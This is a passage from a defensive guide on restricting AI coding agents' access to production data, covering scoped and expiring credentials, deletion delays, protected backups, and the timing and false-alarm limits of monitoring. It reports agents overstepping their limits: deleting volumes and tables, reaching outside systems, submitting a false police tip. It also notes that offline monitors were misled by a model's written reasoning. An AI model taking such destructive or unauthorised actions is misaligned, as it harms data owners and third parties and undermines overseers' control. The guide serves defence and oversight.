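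A limit works only if it covers every way into the system. Railway's 48-hour delay on deleting volumes didn't help PocketOS because it applied only in the dashboard. Railway says its newer *access groups* feature applies the same rules about which projects a person can see across the dashboard, the programming interface, the command-line program and the MCP server. A limit also applies only to particular credentials. If Ruiz's laptop holds a second key that can delete buckets, the agent can use that one.

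### Separate production accounts and read-only access

The first measure is to keep production in its own cloud account, with passwords and keys that work nowhere else. Then, if an agent with only test credentials mistakes production for staging, it can't do any harm there.

The separation fails when someone copies a production credential or address into an everyday set-up. *data loss on production Postgres, need PITR / volume snapshot restore* (2026), a post on Railway's forum, describes a loss on 8 August, when a command used the production database's address for its scratch database. The same mistake erased 22 tables in the Opus 5 case. Railway's automated reply was that it had no automatic snapshots to restore from.

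The second measure is to make read-only access the default. Jarmak recommends designing read and write access separately, because one company found that agents with too little visibility made decisions from partial information. An agent investigating a failed release should be able to read the logs, the configuration and the running version, but not to start a new release.

Read-only access doesn't prevent leaks, and some read-only settings don't reliably prevent writes. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, an administrator can make an account's sessions read-only by default, but the account can switch that default off. To block writes, the administrator has to withhold write permission on the tables.

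### Credentials for one task

Most credentials allow a type of operation rather than one specific operation. In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues give the example of an agent that has permission to transfer money when its task only requires sending $100 to Bob.

Providers differ in how narrow a credential they offer. Twilio's *Restricted API Keys is now in GA* (2025) announced keys that a customer can limit to specific endpoints of its messaging and phone services. In August, dimau asked for a read-only Railway credential in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, and another user replied that there is none. That user suggested instructing the agent to ask before doing anything destructive, which leaves the agent's access unchanged. A stronger option, which Jarmak mentions for platforms like this, is to route the agent's requests through a small service that accepts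 only certain ones. The service holds the broad credential, so the agent never needs it.

Credentials should also expire. In Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model*, each credential lasts only as long as its task and works only with a second secret held by the agent software, so a stolen copy is useless alone. If the PocketOS credential had expired once Crane finished setting up his domains, it would no longer have worked when the agent found it. But expiry does not prevent mistakes made during the task, and a credential that expires too soon can interrupt a long change before it is complete.

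Temporary elevation gives an agent extra access for one named operation, but the access often lasts longer than it should. *Lingering Authority* (2026) uses the term "lingering authority" for access that stays open after the step that justified it. A one-hour grant for a two-minute database change leaves 58 minutes in which the agent can use the access for something else, so the system should withdraw access as soon as the operation finishes.

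### Making one account read-only

The inventory of Ruiz's laptop listed a password for the orders database that could delete every order. Suppose a bug in the shop has now created 212 duplicate orders, and Ruiz wants her agent to remove them. The data team could replace the old access like this:

1. It creates an account called `agent_read` that can only read the orders tables, and changes the old password so that forgotten copies stop working.
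2. It writes a stored procedure, a small program that runs inside the database with its owner's permissions. The procedure copies the orders on an approved list to a holding table, deletes the originals and marks the list as used. If the number of orders doesn't match the approved number, it deletes nothing.
3. The agent finds the duplicates through `agent_read` and writes out their 212 order numbers. Ruiz sends the list to the data team.
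4. A member of the data team checks the list and stores it where the agent can't edit it. A script then creates the account `agent_fix`, which can run that one procedure and expires after 15 minutes.
5. The agent runs the procedure. When it finishes, the script closes the connection and disables the account.

The script has to close the connection because a PostgreSQL password's expiry date blocks only new logins. A session that is already open continues.

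Jarmak's test for such a boundary has three parts. The ordinary identity must fail at the prohibited write, the elevated identity must succeed at the intended action, and nearby destructive actions must still fail under the elevated identity. The set-up passes only if every part holds. For the orders database, the test could look like this:

| Account | Attempt | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| `agent_read` | Delete one order | Denied |
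| `agent_read` | Run the removal procedure | Denied |
| `agent_fix` | Run the procedure on the approved list | 212 orders removed |
| `agent_fix` | Run it again, or on an unapproved list | Nothing removed |
| `agent_fix` | Delete an order directly, or drop the table | Denied |
| `agent_fix` | Create an account or change permissions | Denied |
| `agent_fix` | Log in after the script has disabled it | Denied |

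The second row covers an easy mistake. PostgreSQL lets every account run a new procedure until someone withdraws that permission, so if nobody does, the "read-only" account can still delete orders. The third row matters because developers will ask for the old password back if the elevation path doesn't work.

A person or a script should send these commands directly, because if an agent declines to try a deletion, the test doesn't show whether the database would have refused it. The team should run the test on a restored copy with the same accounts and permissions, then check the first row in production using an order created for the test. Jarmak advises repeating the test after any change to a role, a credential's scope or an endpoint.

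The approved list also limits the total number of orders the agent can delete. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested agents that make payments and found that an attack that split a large payment into small ones succeeded every time without a limit on the total and never with one. If the data team had instead allowed any deletion of up to 50 orders per call, an agent could have emptied the table by calling the procedure repeatedly.

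### Changes through a reviewed pipeline

For planned changes, the company can remove write access from laptops. The agent writes the change, a person reviews it, and a build pipeline applies it with a credential that the agent can't use.

The weak point is the review, because a reviewer can miss one destructive change among many harmless ones. Suppose an agent tidies the labels across the company's cloud set-up, and Terraform produces a 900-line plan of the changes it will make. Forty-one are harmless, but another alters a database setting that Terraform can change only by deleting the database and creating an empty one. The plan ends with "1 to add, 41 to change, 1 to destroy", but a reviewer who has just read 40 label changes may well approve it. In *Trust but Verify?*, Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026) warn that agents can change high-impact files faster than people can review the changes.

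A program can find deletions in a Terraform plan more reliably than a tired reviewer. Terraform can export its plan in a machine-readable form, so the pipeline can stop whenever a plan would delete a database or a storage bucket and require approval from the system's owner. The pipeline should then apply the exact plan that the owner approved, because a plan generated later may differ. This safeguard fails if the agent can edit the check or get a test job to run the agent's commands with the pipeline's credential, as in the path from Ruiz's code repository to the release key.

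### Deletion protection and delayed deletion

Deletion protection is a setting that makes a provider refuse to delete a database or server until someone turns the setting off. Often the same credential can turn off the setting and delete the database or server, so the permission to change the setting should belong to a different account. The setting only prevents deletion of the database as a whole, so an agent can still delete every row in it.

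For storage buckets, keeping old versions of files is a useful equivalent. If the company had turned this on for `shop-exports`, the agent's command would have hidden the current files but left the earlier versions in place, and Amazon won't delete a bucket that still contains old versions. The company could have restored everything, as long as the agent's credential couldn't also delete old versions.

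Railway's main change after the PocketOS incident was to delay deletion. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) announced on 1 May that the 48-hour delay now also covers volumes deleted through the API. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays deleting the volume's backups too. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), a customer asked in August for a faster deletion, and Railway replied that nobody can shorten the delay.

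Railway could have made this change sooner. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), another customer reported losing a volume on 13 April, 11 days before PocketOS did. A Railway employee replied that the documentation already described such deletions as permanent.

The 48-hour window still has three gaps:

- It doesn't cover wiping a volume, which empties it without deleting it. In *Production Data Loss*, the support reply to a customer says there is "no path forward" after a wipe.
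- It doesn't cover deletions inside the database. docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, lost an active business's bookings and financial records to a single database command and asked about recovery. The answer was that PocketOS had lost a whole volume, which is a different situation.
- It can run out before anyone looks. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on Friday, the window closes at 6 p.m. on Sunday. Railway emails a restoration link, so that message should go to an address that someone reads at weekends.

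### Backups the agent cannot touch

Under Jarmak's rule for backups, no credential available to the agent should be able to delete, rewrite or replace them, or shorten how long the company keeps them. This includes indirect access, such as being able to take on a backup administrator's role. The agent may still read when the last backup ran.

Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* states that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and that only exports stored elsewhere survive the deletion of a volume or project. The guide's example creates the storage for those exports inside the same project, but the guide also allows storage at another provider, which is safer.

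Two sums show what a backup is worth:

> greatest data loss = time between backups + time to complete a backup
>
> time out of service = time to notice + time to decide + time to restore + time to check

The first sum includes the time to complete a backup because a deletion may happen just before the newest one finishes. The last usable copy then dates from one full interval before that backup began. If the shop takes 40 orders an hour, day and night, the most it could lose is:

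| Protection | Greatest data loss | Orders lost |
|---|---|---|
| Daily backup that takes 20 minutes | 24 hours 20 minutes | 973 |
| Hourly backup that takes 20 minutes | 1 hour 20 minutes | 53 |
| Log of changes, copied elsewhere every 5 minutes | About 5 minutes | 3 |

The last row describes point-in-time recovery, in which the database replays its log of changes up to a chosen moment. Railway's *Changelog #0290* (2026) announced an early version of the feature three weeks after the PocketOS incident. According to Railway's current documentation, the recovery window is roughly four weeks and starts only after someone has turned the feature on and the first full copy is complete.

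More frequent backups don't make restoring faster. If the database holds 200 GB and the company can restore 50 MB a second, copying the data back takes 67 minutes. With 15 minutes to notice the loss, 10 to decide and 20 to check the result, the shop is closed for almost two hours and misses about 75 more orders.

The company also has to notice the damage while it still has a backup from before it happened. Railway keeps daily backups for six days. If an agent deletes some old customer records and nobody notices for eight days, none of the daily backups will contain them, and the newest backup that does may be a weekly one made several days before the deletion.

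Railway recommends a regular restore drill that records how long the restore took and how old the backup was. Its example restores into a scratch database on the production server. A company should also practice restoring to a new server, because it may have lost the production server when it needs the backup.

### Whether an agent can work out what access it needs

Designing narrow access takes staff time, so a company may be tempted to let the agent propose its own permissions. In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested how well models do this with AuthBench, a benchmark of 120 realistic command-line tasks. For each task, a model sees the instructions and the environment, then writes a policy listing which files the agent may read, change or run. People reviewed the correct answers, and automatic tests checked whether the task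 still worked under the model's policy and whether an attack succeeded.

Leading models often left out permissions that the task required while granting others that it never used, some of them to sensitive files. More reasoning didn't fix this. It only made each model more consistent in setting permissions either too broadly or too tightly.

Results improved when the model first worked through the task and listed everything it might need, then checked each entry and removed those it couldn't justify. Attacks succeeded less often on every model tested, and models that had been too strict completed up to 15.8% more of the tasks involving sensitive files. AuthBench covers files, not database accounts or cloud roles, so it provides only indirect evidence about production access. Still, a company should treat an agent's proposed permissions as a draft for the system's owner to check.

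The owner may not find a single right set of permissions for a task either. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. For about 30% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, Microsoft's interface to its office services, more than one smallest set of permissions was enough, and the alternatives always allowed different operations. The figure for Google was 3.2%. Microsoft's scale gives the same level to a permission that reaches 11 endpoints and one that reaches 355, so the owner should check what each option could delete instead of relying on the level.

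*Aletheia* (2026) checks a draft set of permissions by running a task with everything the agent requested, removing one permission, and running the task again from the same starting point. If the result still passes its tests, the agent probably didn't need that permission. A company can do the same in a test environment, with several runs each time because an agent may act differently from one run to the next.

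### What tight access costs in speed

Companies buy coding agents to get work done faster, but refused requests slow the agents down. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 agents on 89 command-line tasks, first without restrictions and then with no administrator rights, a mostly read-only disk and network access only to approved domains. The restrictions lowered every agent's success rate, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and raised its costs, by 16% to 167%.

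Seven tasks were impossible under the restrictions. Among the rest, nearly all the damage was in tasks whose standard solution the restrictions had broken:

| Tasks | Success without restrictions | Success with restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 whose standard solution still worked | 73.8% | 71.8% |
| 32 that needed a different solution | 70.3% | 54.5% |

The difference in the first row is small enough to be due to chance. A company can therefore predict much of the disruption a proposed policy would cause by running known solutions under it before applying it to any agent.

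Davidovich and colleagues didn't tell the agents about the restrictions. The agents rarely gave up when something blocked them. They built missing tools from source or looked for substitute data, and many ran out of time. Telling an agent what it can't reach and how to request access might save some of that effort, though the researchers didn't test this.

These results concern restrictions on the machine where the agent works. Making the production database read-only should disrupt work less, because most coding tasks never write to production. Developers would mainly lose time waiting for approval. If 50 developers each need write access twice a week and wait 15 minutes each time, the company loses 25 hours a week. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues for judging access controls by the attacks they prevent and also by wrongful refusals, delay and the burden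 on users. A company that records these can see which operations deserve a ready-made procedure like the one for duplicate orders.

The objection is therefore much stronger against tight limits everywhere than against limits on deleting production data. Agents can have wide access to disposable test systems, where mistakes do little harm. Delayed deletion and separate backups hardly slow anyone down, so they are the easiest measures to introduce first. Elevated access needs more care, because if approval takes a day, developers will keep a password with broad access in a file, and an agent may find it.

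## What monitoring can and cannot stop

Some work requires destructive actions, so an agent can still take some of them even after a company has narrowed the agent's access. Many companies rely on monitoring to catch these actions after the fact. The agent acts, the SIEM raises an alert, and someone investigates. Whether this prevents any damage depends largely on how fast the damage happens.

### Whether an alert can arrive in time

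Monitoring can prevent the whole of a loss only if an alert leads to a stop before the harm begins. It can limit a loss already under way if:

> export time + detection time + response time < time the harm takes

Export time is how long a record takes to reach the company's collector. Detection time is how long a rule or a person then takes to recognise the danger. Response time is how long it then takes to stop the action.

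By default, Claude Code sends events every five seconds and metrics, such as running totals of cost, every 60 seconds. A company can shorten both intervals.

The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, but the company had no time to interrupt it, because the agent deleted the volume with a single request that could not be stopped once Railway had accepted it. Even if the company could have stopped the deletion at any point in those nine seconds, an event sent on Claude Code's schedule could have taken up to five seconds to leave the machine, leaving about four to recognise the command and act.

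The Windows user who reported losing 48,218 files in 103 seconds was losing about 468 files a second. If the alarm had depended on metrics, about 28,000 files could have been gone before the first figures arrived. Events are faster, but other delays add up. Suppose the SIEM searches for dangerous commands once a minute and a script needs ten seconds to respond. With five seconds for export, the stop could come 75 seconds after the command starts. At a steady rate of deletion, the results would be:

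| Case | Duration | Script stops it after 75 seconds | Person stops it after 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS volume | 9 seconds | Too late | Too late |
| Files on the Windows computer | 103 seconds | About 35,100 of 48,218 files lost | Too late |
| Ana Ruiz's storage bucket (invented) | 251 seconds | About 30% of the files lost | Too late |

The figure for Ruiz's bucket is based on a rule that looks for the agent software's decision to allow the command. A rule that looked for the command's result would raise its first alert only after the bucket had been deleted.

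The response also has to stop the command that is already running. Halting the model prevents further commands but does not stop the current one. Disabling Ruiz's Amazon key would make Amazon refuse the remaining deletions, usually within seconds. That would not protect files on a laptop, where endpoint software would have to end the process that is deleting them.

A company can run a drill to measure its own delay in detecting and stopping a command. Someone runs a harmless command that matches the alert rule, and the team notes when the event arrives, when the alert appears and when the stop takes effect. At least one drill should happen at night. Claude Code sends a session count whenever a session starts, and Anthropic suggests using this count to verify a new set-up. A scheduled daily test session would extend that check by letting the team tell a quiet day from a broken export.

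### Two harmful commands among 100,000

An alert can arrive in time and still be useless if it is buried among false ones. Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 commands a day, two of which are harmful. Its detector catches 90% of harmful commands and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. On an average day:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | 2 | 99,998 |
| Flagged | 1.8 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 0.2 | 99,498 |

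Only about one alert in 279 would point to a harmful command. Reviewing the alerts at five minutes each would take 42 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than five people. The detector would also miss a harmful command every five days on average.

A more sensitive detector hardly helps. If it caught every harmful command, analysts would have two real cases instead of 1.8 among some 502 alerts. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 0.5% to about 0.0018%, or one false alarm per 55,000 harmless commands.

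A security team can get far more out of an ordinary detector if it has an inventory of what each agent can reach, because it can then monitor only the commands that could do serious damage. Suppose only 1,000 of the 100,000 commands run with credentials that can destroy production data, and both harmful commands are among them. If the team monitored only those 1,000, the same detector would raise about five false alarms a day alongside the 1.8 real ones.

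A blocker with the original error rates would refuse 500 legitimate commands a day, but these refusals may well take less time to resolve than 500 alerts. If 500 developers share the 100,000 commands, each has about one interruption a day. A developer who knows the task can often resolve it in seconds, while an analyst has to reconstruct the task first. The blocker also stops the 1.8 harmful commands before they run, whereas the monitor reports them afterwards. The blocker's false alarms are more disruptive in unattended work, where a wrongly refused command may end a night's job.

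An automatic stop triggered by the monitor would interrupt the same 500 legitimate commands, but later, and perhaps halfway through a database change. The company should limit automatic stops to a few narrow rules whose false alarms it has already counted.

Anthropic reported the same problem on a much larger scale. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems in four incidents during security tests, the company searched about 481 million transcripts for other incidents. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, with no others of similar or worse severity.

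That is one incident for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts. At five minutes each, people would have needed about 767,000 hours to read them all. Using a model as the second reader made the search possible, but the reassuring result depends on that model's judgement. The search also covered months of past records, so it could find damage but not prevent it.

### What closing an alert leaves open

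An analyst can handle an alert correctly and still leave the company as exposed as before. Salomon and colleagues report that the company whose agents dropped two scratch tables in production did not treat the commands as incidents, because the developers had authorised the work and the commands did no harm. That decision was reasonable, but the agents could still reach production without approval prompts.

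Salomon and colleagues argue that a company should track this exposure itself, as it would track a vulnerable version of a program. They call it an "agentic posture vulnerability" and define it by four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. The set-up that makes it possible lasts beyond a single event or session.
2. It applies to at least one kind of task that the company approves or routinely expects.
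3. The agent can reach a consequential effect.
4. That effect goes beyond the agent's mandate, or can happen without the check it requires, or would leave too little evidence to attribute and reconstruct it.

The developers' set-up met all four conditions. The settings and credentials stayed in place, debugging is routine, the agents could drop production tables, and there was no independent safeguard between the agent and the database. An agent running without approval prompts on an isolated test machine would not meet the third condition, because it could not reach production tables.

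The definition covers the set-up rather than any one command because an agent can use the same access to do damage in many ways. If the company responded with an alert for `DROP TABLE`, the agent could still empty a table with `DELETE` or remove the whole database through the cloud provider.

The company records each exposure with an owner, the affected machines and credentials, and a decision to remove the exposure, reduce it, or accept the risk for a fixed period under a named person. To close the record, someone has to re-test every affected setup and show that the agent can no longer cause the effect, can cause only a narrower one, or needs a reliable independent decision first. A month without incidents is not enough, because the agents may have had no reason to drop a table.

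Salomon and colleagues propose responding to the two dropped tables with read-only production access by default, temporary elevated access, and extra authorisation before anyone changes the structure of a production database. The company would then test all three developers' configurations, including that of the developer whose agent never dropped anything.

The same test would apply to the password that let Ruiz's agent delete every order. If 12 developers have it, removing it from her laptop leaves it on 11 others, so the record stays open. Even after the data team replaces it with read-only access, someone should try a deletion from each laptop, in case one holds another credential that allows deletion.

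Salomon and colleagues accept that none of the underlying risks is new. Security guidance already warns about excessive permissions, and their proposal mostly changes who has to deal with them and for how long. Their definition has no severity score and is so broad that a large share of developers' laptops would probably meet it. A register with 400 nearly identical entries would be as hard to use as 500 daily alerts, so a company should open one record for each shared cause, such as a database account with excessive permissions, and list the affected machines under it.

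The option to accept a risk is the weakest part, because a company can meet the record-keeping requirement while the agent keeps its access. An expiry date helps only if somebody enforces it. There is also no evidence yet that companies that keep such records lose less data. But the central argument doesn't depend on that evidence, because closing an alert doesn't change the agent's permissions.

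### How AI companies watch their own agents

Anthropic and OpenAI build the models, run agents at very large scale and have strong reasons to watch them closely. Their recent disclosures include actual monitoring delays, which companies seldom publish.

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. In one test on 18 July, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia police form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 or 8 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

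Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police website had marked the tip as spam and nobody had forwarded it. The tip therefore did little harm, but Anthropic's monitoring played no part in limiting it. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

The four incidents in the security tests are more serious. In one, a model deleted records at a real company. The runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so even a monitor that took an hour to raise an alarm might have limited the damage. But nobody was watching those runs for this behaviour, and Anthropic found three of the incidents only through a later search of about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, and the fourth incident,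 from January, came to light in August.

Anthropic then tested its monitors on the three incidents it had studied most closely. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught the behaviour reliably. Auto mode's classifier would have blocked two of the three. New offline monitors, which read transcripts afterwards, would have missed one because the model's written reasoning misled them. These results are useful, but the test favoured the monitors because their developers already knew what they should detect. The models were also carrying out simulated attacks without the usual product safeguards, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

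Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, describes a classifier that detects attempts to leave a test environment. This preventive control blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has externally reviewed Anthropic's monitoring. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

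This review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions. METR is also investigating the four security-test incidents under a separate agreement that gives it access to transcripts and staff. That investigation should provide more evidence of how the monitoring performed.

OpenAI's record shows faster detection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out the company's approach, and a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes it in detail. On 20 September, an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot from an environment that was not supposed to allow it. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the job only after 2.5 hours, so most of the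 delay came after the alert.

| Case | Time until detection | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agent in training | Within 15 minutes | Job stopped after 2.5 hours |
| Anthropic, false police tip | 72 days | Police told 9 or 10 days later |
| Anthropic, January security test | About seven months | Affected parties notified |

OpenAI now has a central system, Control Room, that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The halt takes effect where the model runs, so it doesn't depend on each researcher's program having a stop function. The delay comes from a stored copy of the permission to run, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. If Control Room fails, the models stop too. The Claude apps gateway, by contrast, lets requests through by default when its database fails.

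The 35 seconds start when the halt is ordered, so they don't include the time taken to detect the problem and decide to halt. An agent working at the speed of the Windows deletion would delete about 16,400 files in those 35 seconds, and a command already running could continue.

OpenAI combines monitoring with advance checks for the coding agents its own staff use. These agents can reach the internet, the company's Slack, its source code and its internal infrastructure, and 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI monitors all internal use that involves tools. Before staff get a new model, OpenAI replays records of earlier Codex work to see how the model tends to behave. Employees who use Codex must generally turn on Auto-review, which sends risky-looking actions back to the user. Even with complete coverage and its own specialists, OpenAI doesn't rely on monitoring alone to stop risky commands.

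An ordinary company is unlikely to respond faster than OpenAI did in September, especially at night. Its advantage is that its agents mostly do routine work on systems it controls, so it can narrow their permissions without holding up research on the model itself.

### What monitoring does well

Monitoring can limit harm that builds up slowly. Suppose an agent is scheduled to delete closed customer accounts every night, but a mistake in its instructions makes it delete 300 active accounts each time as well. If someone checks the number of active accounts against the previous day's each morning, the company can stop the job after losing 300. If nobody checks for 30 days, it loses 9,000. A company that keeps daily backups for only six days can no longer restore most of those accounts from backup.

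Permissions could not easily have prevented this, since the agent was supposed to delete accounts. A nightly limit on deletions would have helped, but only if someone had guessed the right number. Monitoring is well suited to this kind of harm, which comes from many actions that are each permitted and look suspicious only when added up.

It also makes recovery faster and more accurate, because the data team has to know which point in time to restore the database to. With a record of the deletion at 14:02:24, the team can restore to a moment just before it and lose almost no data. If the team knows only that the data vanished sometime that afternoon, it may have to go back to noon and rebuild two hours of orders, or spend two hours comparing copies while the shop is closed.

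Attribution matters even when the data is safe. If a reviewer can trace a deletion to an agent, a request and a permission rule, the company can correct that rule. Otherwise it may blame the developer whose credential the agent used and leave the rule in place for the next session.

Monitoring can also reveal access that nobody has listed. A connection event from an unfamiliar MCP server, or a production login from a laptop that should reach only test systems, shows that the inventory is wrong. These alerts are usually more useful than alerts about single commands because they are rarer and each one can lead to a lasting fix before any harm occurs. Refused attempts are useful in the same way, since three refused deletions of the same bucket suggest that the task or its instructions need correcting.

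A company still needs monitoring even if it blocks harmful commands and restricts what agents can do. A blocker that detects 90% of harmful commands lets one in ten through, and a permission that was right in March may be too broad by June. Preventive controls reduce how often the company depends on monitoring, but it still needs monitoring to find where those controls have stopped working.

### Choosing between blocking, approval and review

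The choice for each action depends on whether the company can undo it, how fast it does harm, and how often agents need it. Reversibility comes first, because a mistake that is easy to reverse does not need to be caught in time.

1. If the company has shown in a test that it can undo the action cheaply and completely, let the agent act and review a sample afterwards. This holds even for very fast actions.
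2. If it can't, compare the speed of the harm with the delay measured in a drill. When the harm is clearly slower, an alert with a tested way to stop the action may be enough.
3. If the harm is faster, or nobody knows how fast it is, something has to stop the action beforehand. Block it if agents never need it. Require a second person's approval if they need it rarely.
4. If agents need a fast, irreversible action often, change the action. Delay the deletion, keep a copy, or replace broad access with a procedure that can do only the intended part.

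The fourth step is necessary because approval doesn't scale. At five minutes each, three requests a week take a reviewer 15 minutes, and the reviewer can read each one properly. Five hundred a day would take 42 hours, the same as the alerts, and would cause approval fatigue.

Applied to the systems in Ruiz's company, the rule gives:

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Speed of harm | How often agents need it | Control |
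|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit code on a branch | Yes | Seconds | Constantly | Review before merging |
| Delete the bucket of customer invoices | No | Minutes | Never | Block in Amazon's permissions |
| Change the structure of the orders database | Only by restoring a backup | Seconds | A few times a month | Approval of the exact change |
| Remove duplicate orders | Yes, from the holding table | Seconds | Weekly | Limited procedure with an approved list |
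| Remove closed customer accounts | For six days, from backups | Days | Every night | Nightly limit and a morning check |

The answers can change without any change to the agent. If the company kept protected old versions of the invoices, it could undo the deletion, although blocking deletions still wouldn't interfere with any agent's work, since no agent needs to delete invoices. Conversely, if the backups of customer accounts stopped working, the nightly job would move from the second step to the third, and the morning check would no longer be enough. The data team should therefore tell whoever sets the agents' permissions when a restore drill fails.

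Speed is the hardest of the three to judge in advance. The 22 tables in the Opus 5 case disappeared during a command that looked like a comparison, and nobody would have classed it as a fast deletion. The rule should therefore consider the credential and the system it reaches before individual commands. If a credential can destroy production data in one request, a company should assume that an agent will eventually send that request and that the alert will arrive after it.
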